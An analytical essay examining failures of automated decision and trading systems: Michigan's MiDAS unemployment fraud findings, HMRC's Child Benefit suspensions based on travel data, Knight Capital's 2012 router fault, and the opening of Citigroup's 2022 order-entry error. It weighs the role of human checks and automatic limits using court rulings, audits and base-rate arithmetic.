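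The questionnaire made matters worse for people who replied. Judge Alice Batchelder reproduced it in her partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. The form did not contain the word "fraud". Its first question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and MiDAS ignored the answer "No". The second asked why the claimant believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers.

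| Claimant's response | Result |
|---|---|
| Needed the money | Intentional fraud |
| Someone else filed the claim or reported for the claimant | Intentional fraud |
| Had not been paid yet, reported net pay instead of gross, misunderstood the reporting rules, or thought the employer reported the earnings | Overpayment by mistake, which the claimant had to repay |
| "Other" | Case left the automatic process |
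| No reply in time | Intentional fraud |

The form had no option for people who believed they qualified for the benefits. If a laid-off worker truthfully ticked that she had needed the money, the system labeled her a fraudster, even if she had reported everything correctly.

Batchelder also worked out what a small debt could become. A claimant accused of wrongly receiving $400 would owe that sum plus a penalty of $1,600, with interest at 1% a month, compounded daily. After four years, the bill would be

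(400 + 1,600) × (1 + 0.12/365)¹⁴⁶⁰ ≈ $3,232

This may overstate the penalty for such a small sum. The U.S. District Court described the penalty as two to four times the overpayment, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500. At twice the overpayment, the bill would be about $1,939. Most states charged penalties of only 10% to 15%, according to Stephen Geskey, a senior agency official whom the plaintiffs also sued.

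### Treating silence as a confession

The system made most of its automatic fraud findings because people did not respond, according to a US Department of Labor investigation that Batchelder cites. Not responding is evidence of fraud only if people who commit fraud are less likely to respond than honest people.

Suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 people, 100 of whom lied, and 60% of both the liars and the honest people never answer its questionnaire. MiDAS treats silence as fraud, so it makes 600 fraud findings, 540 of them against honest people. That is 90%, the same as the share of honest people among everyone flagged, so the questionnaire has added no information.

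Even when silence is evidence of fraud, a low base rate can leave most findings false, as it did with the hypothetical fraud detector. If 90% of cheats and 45% of honest people stay silent, the rule produces fraud findings against 90 cheats and 405 honest people, so about 82% of the findings are false. Silence would have to be far more common among cheats than among honest people to justify the rule.

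Honest people could fail to respond for many reasons. MiDAS searched up to six years back, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since found work, moved house or stopped checking their accounts. It used the address on file, and the post office returned thousands of letters as undeliverable. In older cases, honest people were more likely to miss the letter, and the agency could add more interest to the debt.

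### What the lawsuits established

None of the rulings cited here followed a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2018 *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions* takes its facts from the plaintiffs' complaint, as is standard at that stage. The later rulings draw on documents and testimony, which support some of the allegations better than others.

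| Claim about the system | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Silence or certain answers led to a fraud finding | Evidence in the case, which both sides of the appeal court accepted |
| Some questionnaires never went out, or went to dormant accounts | Plaintiffs' allegation; Batchelder wrote that many letters piled up at the agency |
| The agency left more than 90% of calls about appeals unanswered | Plaintiffs and Batchelder, who both credit the auditor general |
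| The agency removed judges from fraud appeals after they objected to its practices | Plaintiffs' allegation, which Batchelder repeats |
| The four remaining plaintiffs did not see the notices | Their own accounts; computer logs show that somebody used all four online accounts around that time |

In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the four could not sue two of the agency's supervisors. The majority reasoned that the agency had sent these plaintiffs notices and let them appeal before taking any money, and that no earlier case had clearly found such a procedure unlawful. The judges would have ruled the same way if staff had run the whole process. But they agreed that it made no sense to let a computer program make findings about intent, or to spread income over weeks in which a person may not have earned it.

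Even a prompt appeal did not always protect people. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in a separate class action, learned in December 2014 that the agency was demanding $19,910 from him. He protested on time through its website, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The state's hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency did not examine what he had submitted until September, when it cancelled the finding and returned his money.

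### With and without staff

The agency first reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made on its own. There was no fraud in 20,965 of them (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

Accounts differ on who carried out this review. The plaintiffs and Batchelder say the auditor general did, while Michigan Building Trades says the agency did, working with the US Department of Labor. It was almost certainly the agency, which in 2016 described reviewing more than 20,000 such cases itself. The confusion may come from a separate audit with a failure rate of 92%, close to the review's 93%. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the auditor general found in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals had upheld the fraud finding.

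The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified with some staff involvement. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, as it reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, published the final figures that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

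| | Computer alone: cases reviewed | Reversed | Staff involved: cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early results | 22,427 | 93% | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final results, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% | 22,589 | 44% |

The final figures are better evidence because they cover every finding that people had not appealed. News reports usually quote the 93%.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so they still owed the overpayment but not the penalty. The share of accused people who had been entitled to all the money they received must therefore be lower than the 85% of fraud findings that were reversed.

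### Did the staff make the difference?

Cases with some staff involvement had about half the reversal rate of the others. Human checks may have helped, but the comparison cannot show by how much, because the cases were not randomly assigned. A case left the automatic process if the claimant ticked "Other" but stayed in it if the claimant never answered, so staff probably saw more files that contained an explanation, which are easier to judge correctly. They may also have received more cases that looked like real fraud.

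"Staff involvement" could also be minimal. An employee opened Cole's case, but MiDAS decided it. When staff decided cases, they could use the same rules as the software. The U.S. District Court noted that these rules required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to respond.

In Michelle Davison's file, for example, employees' names appear beside all but one of the relevant entries. In October 2014, the agency sent her a questionnaire at an address where she says she no longer lived. A notice sent to the same address came back undeliverable. She phoned the agency in December with her new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and in January 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud. She won a late appeal in 2017. The people on her case had enough information to see that her failure to reply might not be a sign of fraud, but they ignored it or followed rules that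 didn't account for it.

According to the agency's breakdown of the 6,872 reversals, 72% of them, or about 4,950, involved findings based on wages averaged over a quarter. Staff had accepted these averages. A rule against accusing anyone on the basis of an average could have removed more errors than any amount of careful checking under the old rule. It would have left about 9,500 of the 14,454 accusations, and the later review would have reversed about 1,920 of those, or 20%.

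Even the 20% is uncertain, because the review reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and many employers were slow to do so. Some of the people it cleared may have worked while claiming benefits.

### What happened to the penalties

The fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. That December, the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

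False accusations account for only part of this growth. Batchelder attributes an increase of $152 million to the agency's "brief use of MiDAS", but in the complaint, that increase covers late 2012 to October 2016, about twice as long as the automatic findings lasted. The agency refunded only $20.8 million in total. Often it had nothing to refund because it had not collected the penalty. In the review of cases with staff involvement, it owed money in 13% of the reversals.

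Whether MiDAS defeated its purpose depends on whether the goal was to raise revenue or to catch fraud. It may well have succeeded at raising revenue. The refunds and a later $20 million settlement come to about $41 million, far less than the growth of the fund, although this leaves out the cost of the software, the reviews and the lawsuits. Its success at catching fraud is unclear. About 18,900 findings survived re-examination, but no published figure shows how many of those cases the old process would have found.

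Michigan's system failed on accuracy and customer service. Most of its accusations were wrong, and the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). But the state had no financial reason to end the system while the penalties kept coming in, unlike the Australian government, which lost money on Robodebt.

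### How the automatic findings ended

In April 2015 claimants sued the agency in federal court in Zynda v. Arwood. The US Department of Labor then learned that software was deciding fraud cases and warned that this violated federal law, which requires a public employee hired on merit to establish the facts and decide. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director, replied that no federal rule prohibited it, according to Batchelder. She had refused Geskey's advice to abolish the logic tree that turned answers into findings, but he still helped her argue the agency's case.

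The agency nevertheless switched off the automatic findings in August 2015. It said it had discovered false accusations, and denied that the federal warning was the reason. In November the Department of Labor reported that the agency's practices had broken federal law in six ways.

The agency settled the Zynda case in early 2017. It agreed to review the automatic findings and suspend collection of the resulting debts, and the agreement made its new practices binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). That July the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, as the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reports.

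Michigan also passed a law that prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because an employee who opened a file, saw no reply and recorded fraud would arguably satisfy the law. Roughly the same thing happened to Davison. The plaintiffs alleged that after August 2015 staff used no more discretion than the software had. The agency said that trained staff now investigated every case and contacted the claimant or the employer if they needed more information. If they did, their investigations would close much of the gap in the law.

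By February 2019, the state had refunded the $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, an average of about $520 each (Michigan Governor's Office, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). About 500 people had not yet claimed their money.

Bauserman's class action took longer. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the class could include only people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015. In 2022 the court ruled that they could seek damages for a violation of the state constitution, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). A judge approved the settlement in January 2024 for a class of about 3,000 people, an average of about $6,700 each before any legal fees. Most of the people MiDAS had accused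 received nothing from the settlement.

### From too many accusations to too few checks

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency made the opposite mistake. To pay people faster, it removed fraud controls from MiDAS, according to a state audit reported by Bridge Michigan. The agency handled 2.8 million claims between mid-March and November 2020, and received six years' worth of claims in seven months, according to a letter from the Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity (2020).

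Hiring more people also created a risk. Auditors found that the agency had not properly checked the backgrounds of more than 5,500 new employees, according to WKAR's *State audit finds unemployment agency practices made it vulnerable to fraud* (2022). SBAM's *Audit finds $3.9B in UIA overpayments* describes another audit, in which auditors blamed weak management for an application process that did not meet federal rules. For nine months, the agency paid people whose unemployment may have been unrelated to the pandemic.

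A later audit found that the agency had also set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time and might have missed $840 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The auditors blamed faulty programming in MiDAS. Michigan had first penalised people without evidence and then paid claims without enough checks, and in both periods it lacked a reliable way to notice that the software was wrong.

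In July 2026 NPR reported that Michigan's automated eligibility system had also wrongly denied people Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Even if the state later restores someone's coverage, they may already have been harmed by going without treatment.

The consulting firm Deloitte has the contract to replace MiDAS. The agency's director had hoped to have the new system running by 2025, according to Carr. Its tax functions went live in February 2026 under the name MiUI. The agency wants the new system to check claimants' and employers' information against other government databases, according to *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic era issues* (2023). MiDAS also began many of its fraud cases by comparing databases. These checks are useful if a mismatch leads someone to ask the employer for weekly wages, but they are dangerous if the mismatch starts a ten-day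 countdown to a fraud finding.

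## Britain's Child Benefit travel checks: what happened when one human check was removed

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, also used a mismatch between databases to decide whom to investigate, and stopped people's payments before asking them anything. Between August and October 2025 it suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had left the country. About 14,400 of them were still entitled to it.

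In 2024 HMRC had run a pilot of the same scheme, in which experienced staff looked at payroll records before anyone lost a payment. A larger share of the people investigated turned out to be ineligible in the pilot than in the full scheme. Agencies seldom run a system both with and without a check, so the comparison is valuable. But HMRC changed other things when it removed the check, so estimating the check's effect takes some care.

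### Looking for parents who had moved abroad

A parent generally has to live in the UK to receive Child Benefit. About 6.9 million families get it, at a cost of £13.3 billion in 2024–25. The fullest account of the travel checks is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. According to the report, HMRC may hear nothing from a family between the first claim for a newborn and the child's 16th birthday. A parent who emigrates without telling HMRC can therefore keep collecting the money for years. HMRC estimated that it overpaid £270 million of Child Benefit in 2024–25 through fraud and error. Undeclared moves abroad were one of the main causes.

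To find these parents, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which holds the passenger information that airlines submit before a flight. The Home Office sent back the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. It also warned HMRC that the records alone could not establish where somebody lived.

The records list people who were due to fly, whether or not they did. One woman never boarded her plane because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, but HMRC stopped her benefit, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. At first the matching covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and took the ferry home appeared not to have returned.

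In Northern Ireland the gap was wider, because many people there use Dublin Airport and the land border has no UK passport checks. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy in May 2025 and returned through Dublin. HMRC wrote to her that "we have no record of your return" and stopped her payments.

The UK does not collect border-control data on people leaving the country, and the Home Office could not share its data on arrivals through the system it used. A match therefore meant only that the Home Office had a record of a journey out and none of a journey back. HMRC applied an adverse default when it stopped payments on that basis, and the claimant had never been responsible for keeping the missing record.

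### From the pilot to the rollout

In the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. Experienced compliance staff then searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct tax from wages. If a claimant had kept a job in the UK during or after the supposed absence, HMRC dropped the case. This took some judgment, since a company pension or a salary from an international employer doesn't show that a person lives in Britain. The check removed 12% of the matches.

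HMRC made three changes before the first rollout in August 2025, only two of them on purpose.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered by the travel records | 12 months | Five years |
| Payroll check | Before HMRC opened an enquiry | At the end of the enquiry |
| Letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (EEA) | Six pages | 14 pages, with over 70 questions |
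| Payments | Stopped when the enquiry opened | Stopped when the enquiry opened |
| No reply to the letter | Payments ended | Payments ended |

HMRC moved the payroll check because it didn't have the staff. It had planned to use people who had worked on tax credits, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. A minister had earlier given Parliament a different reason in a written answer, HM Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), which said that HMRC had left out the check "in order to streamline the process".

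HMRC introduced the longer letter because the pilot had shown that it needed more information about people who could claim from abroad under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU. But it sent the letter to everybody who had travelled to an EEA country, including British families on holiday. Claimants had to supply travel tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor. HMRC had not tested the form, and it cannot say how many people received it, though it believes most did.

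Nobody decided to extend the travel records to five years. The share of claimants who matched was about the same as before, so HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun. The longer period brought in old holidays and some absences from before the child was born. Simon Pilbrow, a Tesco employee, lost his payments over a five-day trip to Vienna in 2023, although he had flown both ways through Heathrow. He told The Detail that his payroll record would have shown he lived in Britain (*HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*).

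HMRC maintains that it made no automated decisions, because a member of staff decided on each suspension. That may be true, but the staff had little to base a decision on. The remaining checks covered such things as whether the claimant had died, worked abroad for the government or was already under investigation. None could show whether an ordinary parent had come home from holiday, so on that question the staff's review of the Home Office's match had become nominal.

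### How much difference the check made

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed. The last row of the table adds the share of suspended claimants who turned out to be eligible.

| Results as of April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
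| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Eligible or removed, in total | 1,938 (46%) | 14,156 (59%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Suspended claimants who were eligible | 1,411 of 3,656 (39%) | 14,156 of 23,794 (59%) |

HMRC often gives the pilot a success rate of 61%, which is a share of the 3,656 enquiries it opened after the payroll check had removed 527 people. The rollout's 38% includes people the check would have removed, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the decline. Excluding the rollout's 5,327 payroll cases leaves 18,467 claimants, of whom 9,010 (49%) were ineligible.

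The fall from 61% to 49% must have causes other than the missing check. Keeping the check from the start would have spared up to 5,327 people, about 38% of those who wrongly lost their payments. The other 8,829 would still have lost theirs. Payroll records don't cover parents who are self-employed or have no job, and the pilot had also suspended many eligible people. The National Audit Office reported in its summary of the findings that over 8,000 eligible claimants were suspended without warning, but this figure apparently excludes everyone the later payroll check cleared.

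HMRC says the share of ineligible claims was lower because it became more lenient. Once the complaints began, it let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. The auditors thought this had probably made it easier to pass. The payroll check HMRC brought back was also simpler than the original and tended to favour the claimant. Some people who passed in the rollout might therefore have failed in the pilot.

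HMRC may also have made the opposite error of counting eligible people as ineligible. It ended the payments of people who did not reply, who may have included eligible people who missed the letter or gave up on the form. Monthly totals in a letter from HMRC's chief executive to the House of Commons Treasury Committee suggest how much this might matter (Marks, 2026). HMRC had found about 1,000 people ineligible by the end of December and 9,600 by the end of February, after the extra time to reply had run out. The total then fell to 9,300 by late July as some claimants successfully asked HMRC to reconsider.

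Failing to reply is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, because a parent who has emigrated is less likely to open a letter sent to a British address and cannot truthfully prove that she lives there. But HMRC has not published how many of its findings are based on a missing reply.

Because these findings arrived slowly, they misled people on both sides. In mid-November 2025, HMRC officials told the Cabinet Office in an internal report that they still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible. Figures published six weeks later showed more than 17,000 legitimate claimants and only 1,019 incorrect claims, or 4.3%, The Detail reported. Eligible people had answered first, which made the scheme look far worse than it was. HMRC had also wrongly counted cases it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance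 exercise* (2026). By July, with nearly every case closed, the ineligible share was 39%, compared with 27% for the hypothetical fraud detector.

In Northern Ireland the scheme did worse than that detector. Of the 826 people HMRC investigated there, 744 (90%) were eligible. If Northern Ireland had also made up about 3.5% of the pilot, it would have had more than 100 enquiries, probably enough to reveal the problem if anyone had broken down the results by region.

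### A workshop in May

At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the payroll check and lengthen the letter. HMRC told the auditors that these staff had felt empowered to decide this themselves. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and no committee had the job of approving its move from pilot to routine use. HMRC's internal audit later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the changes.

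One outside body, a review board led by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, had to consider whether HMRC could expand the scheme, because the data sharing relied on the Digital Economy Act. HMRC presented the pilot's results to the board in April and asked in June to make the scheme permanent. Between those dates, the workshop had removed a safeguard that helped produce the results. HMRC did not tell the board, which recommended approval based on results from a process that HMRC no longer intended to use.

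HMRC did not think it had a duty to tell the board about removing the payroll check. The board's job was to judge whether the data sharing was lawful and proportionate, and HMRC considered the check an internal matter that came after the sharing. This is a defensible reading of the rules, but it left nobody outside the team to ask how removing the check would affect people. The board has since said it would expect to be told of major changes, and it now asks departments every year to declare them.

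Before the rollout, HMRC expected eligible claimants to face a "small additional administrational burden", affecting less than 1% of recipients. It thought this better than asking every family to prove its eligibility from time to time. That is reasonable when comparing the total burden, since the first rollout reached only about 0.3% of families. But the burden on each of those families was larger than HMRC had assumed. James Willis, an engineer in Devon, lost his payments after travelling to Ireland for his sister's funeral. He told The Detail that HMRC had warned him it could take up to ten weeks to restart them after he sent his documents.

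According to the internal report that The Detail obtained, officials stopped the money first because this protected public funds and had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the first rollout between August 2025 and February 2026, nearly one for each enquiry.

The calls were the first warning to reach HMRC's managers. They tracked the number of ineligible claims found and the money saved, but had no target or direct measure for how the scheme treated claimants. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole had not risen. HMRC had started slowly, with about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, and could have examined the new process before expanding it. Instead, it was opening more than 5,000 enquiries a week by late October.

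HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, and stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. The auditors credit HMRC with making changes within two to four weeks, but in the two weeks from 13 October it opened about 9,800 enquiries, roughly two-fifths of the total. If it had paused at the first clear sign of trouble to look into the calls, it would have spared thousands of eligible people.

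### A partial reversal

The first rollout partly defeated its purpose, though not in the way Robodebt did. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, and its older methods did not reliably find parents who had left the country without telling it. But HMRC's stated aim was to cut losses while still paying the right people at the right time, and the rollout made it worse at the second part for some 14,000 families.

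The savings were also well below the £128 million HMRC had assumed for the year. The saving per claim was almost exactly as planned, at roughly £6,300, but HMRC found around 9,500 ineligible claims instead of the 20,475 it had expected. At the pilot's rate of 54%, the same 23,794 matches would have produced about 12,800 ineligible claims, so the lower rate explains perhaps a third of the shortfall. The rest comes from enquiries that HMRC never opened, largely because it had to stop and repair the process.

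The £60 million is an estimate. A family with two children receives about £2,340 a year, so £6,300 equals more than two and a half years of payments. How much HMRC saved probably depends on how long these parents would otherwise have kept claiming. Still, the scheme almost certainly paid for itself. HMRC had budgeted £28 million over five years for this and some smaller compliance work, and even if it had spent all of that on the first rollout, it would have saved more than it spent. HMRC has not yet worked out what the repairs cost.

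No figure measures the loss of trust either. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC cites this as a sign that the harm was limited, but people had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress, so the total is a poor measure of what 14,000 families went through. The Treasury Committee criticised HMRC's approach as cavalier, according to the Public Accounts Committee's notice of a further parliamentary inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026).

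### Starting again with 50 cases a week

On 29 October 2025, HMRC decided to restore the payroll check. It trained the new temporary staff to do a simplified version, and by 14 November they had reviewed all the open cases and reinstated 5,327 payments without claimants having to do anything. In May, HMRC had treated the choice as one between the full check and none. A simplified check would have been good enough to decide whose payments to leave alone, even if it sometimes cleared the wrong person, because HMRC could have returned to doubtful cases later.

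HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026. It now checks payroll records first, then writes to the claimant and allows a month for a reply. It suspends payments only if the claimant doesn't reply, and the claimant then has another month before HMRC makes a decision. The first letter is much shorter, and HMRC no longer asks for letters from schools and doctors. The Home Office now also matches ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, and HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland.

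At first HMRC capped new enquiries at 50 a week, with a separate team checking how staff handled every case. It raised the cap to 100 a week in the second half of April. The first rollout had also started slowly, but a slow start limits the damage from a mistake only if people wait for the results before they speed up.

Marks reports that by 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and moved the scheme back to routine operation. At 50 and then 100 a week, it would have opened fewer than 2,000, so it must have sped up considerably. It had closed only about 650 cases. Almost half of these claimants were ineligible, which Marks compares favourably with 39% in the first rollout. But the new figure excludes people removed at the start by the payroll check, and with the same exclusion, the first rollout's figure was 49%. The targeting may therefore be no better than before, although the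 early closures are an unreliable guide, as they were in 2025. The clearer improvement is that eligible parents who answer the letter in time no longer lose payments while HMRC investigates.

HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government forecast in 2024. To recover some of the difference, it wants to look further back for people who may have left the country, which it previously did unintentionally. It plans to exclude absences from before a family's Child Benefit award and to avoid investigating the same person twice for the same risk.

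## Knight Capital: a trading system that ruined its owner in 45 minutes

On the morning of 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The company lost over $460 million on shares that no customer had asked for. It had far less time to notice the fault than HMRC, which had weeks to notice that its travel checks were going wrong.

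*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### What the router was for

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, sent customers' orders to trading venues where they could be filled. One venue may not have enough sellers to fill a large purchase, so SMARS could split an order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and send them to several venues. It was meant to fill each parent order quickly and then stop.

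On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange started a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written router code so its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg, but this caused no harm for seven years because Knight did not use it during that time.

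The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe only if Knight removed the old code from all eight of the router's servers. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag activated the new programme on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

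Suppose a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought them 100 at a time. A working counter would have stopped it after ten purchases, but the eighth server kept buying. On average, each of the 212 orders led to nearly 19,000 trades totaling about 1.9 million shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled but did not pass this information to the router.

### 1 August 2012, minute by minute

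The SEC gives few clock times for the morning. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, adds an analysis of trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange, and a news report quoted on Slashdot gives the time of the exchange's first call to Knight.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | A Knight system starts to e-mail staff about an error in the router |
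| 9:30 | The market opens; in the first minute, volume on the exchange is 12% above its recent average |
| 9:32 | In the third minute, volume is 116% above average |
| About 9:35 | Exchange officials call Knight about price swings in dozens of stocks |
| 9:58 | Volume peaks at about six times the average |
| About 10:15 | The faulty orders have stopped and volume is close to normal |

Knight's own trades moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Wagner (2012) reports in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14.

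By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, as IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market* reports, so Knight was left with nearly all these positions. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares at a discount. Wagner puts the final loss at $461.1 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

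Knight's own shares lost 75% of their value in two days, according to *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012). On 6 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that a group of investors had put in $400 million. They received a 73% stake, according to HousingWire's *Knight Capital rises, investors rescue brokerage through $400 million stock sale*. The company survived, but its previous shareholders kept only about a quarter of it, and it merged with one of the investors the following year.

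### Unread e-mails and an unconnected limit

Knight's first chance to prevent the loss came before the market opened. The same missing update affected some early orders, and between 8:01 and 9:30 an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who had opened the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to find the cause. The wording was obscure, but the error involved a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier and appeared on the day new code went into use, which was good reason to investigate.

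After the market opened, senior staff saw that something was wrong. A large position was building up in the 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The staff's monitoring tool showed positions but not the limits on them, so they had to remember the limits. The tool raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, the staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

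The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million. If Knight's unwanted positions, $6.65 billion in total, had built up at an even pace, they would have passed that limit in less than a second. Even at a hundredth of that pace, they would have passed it in under a minute and a half. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. It had the technology to do so, since it automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

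The router also capped how far an order's price could be from the market price. The cap did not apply to orders for the opening auction that customers had sent before the market opened, which included all 212.

### A repair that made things worse

Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response when software fails, but on those servers the new code had kept the flag from activating Power Peg. Once it was gone, incoming orders set off the old function there too.

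If orders were spread evenly over the servers, the staff's repair raised the share of orders that went wrong from one in eight to all of them. The SEC does not say when they made it or how much it added to the loss.

Knight's staff could not repair the router without understanding the fault, but they could have disconnected it. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to do so. According to the report quoted on Slashdot, the exchange had to call several times before it decided to shut the firm off.

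Knight had some reason to hesitate before it stopped trading. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) explains that a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade, has to stay in the market unless there is a major error. But unexplained trades on this scale were surely a major error, and traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that they were astonished Knight took so long to stop.

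### Deciding in advance when to stop

The harm from a faulty system grows with T, the time until somebody stops it. At a trading firm, T has three parts:

T = n + d + s

where n is the time people need to notice the problem, d the time they need to diagnose it, and s the time they need to stop the system. At Knight, n was about five minutes at most. Nearly all the delay came from d, because the staff treated a diagnosis as a condition for stopping.

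Disconnecting the router at 9:40, five minutes after the exchange first called, would have avoided more than three-quarters of the loss if the loss built up evenly. The actual saving would probably have been larger, because trading was much lighter in the first few minutes. A person with clear authority to stop the system first and investigate later could therefore have saved most of the money.

An automatic limit could have saved even more. It takes effect without waiting for someone to notice the problem, so the loss depends on the size of the limit instead of how quickly staff react. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At the same rate, a cap of $100 million on those positions would have held the loss to about $7 million.

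Automatic limits are also a form of supervision, because people decide how much risk is acceptable beforehand, when they have time to think. When harm builds up faster than people can diagnose it, which was Wiener's worry about fast machines, such a limit may protect better than a person watching a screen.

The limit has to apply to the combined value of purchases and short sales. Knight had $6.65 billion at risk, but its purchases and short sales differed by only about $350 million, so a limit on the difference would have counted about a twentieth of the risk. A limit that is too low would stop legitimate trading on busy days, and staff might then raise it or switch it off.

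### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A trading error at Citigroup in London ten years later is a test, because Citigroup had warnings, automatic blocks and people assigned to watch. Two regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) agree on most of the facts.

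On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth over $7,000, so this created a basket worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked the total in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

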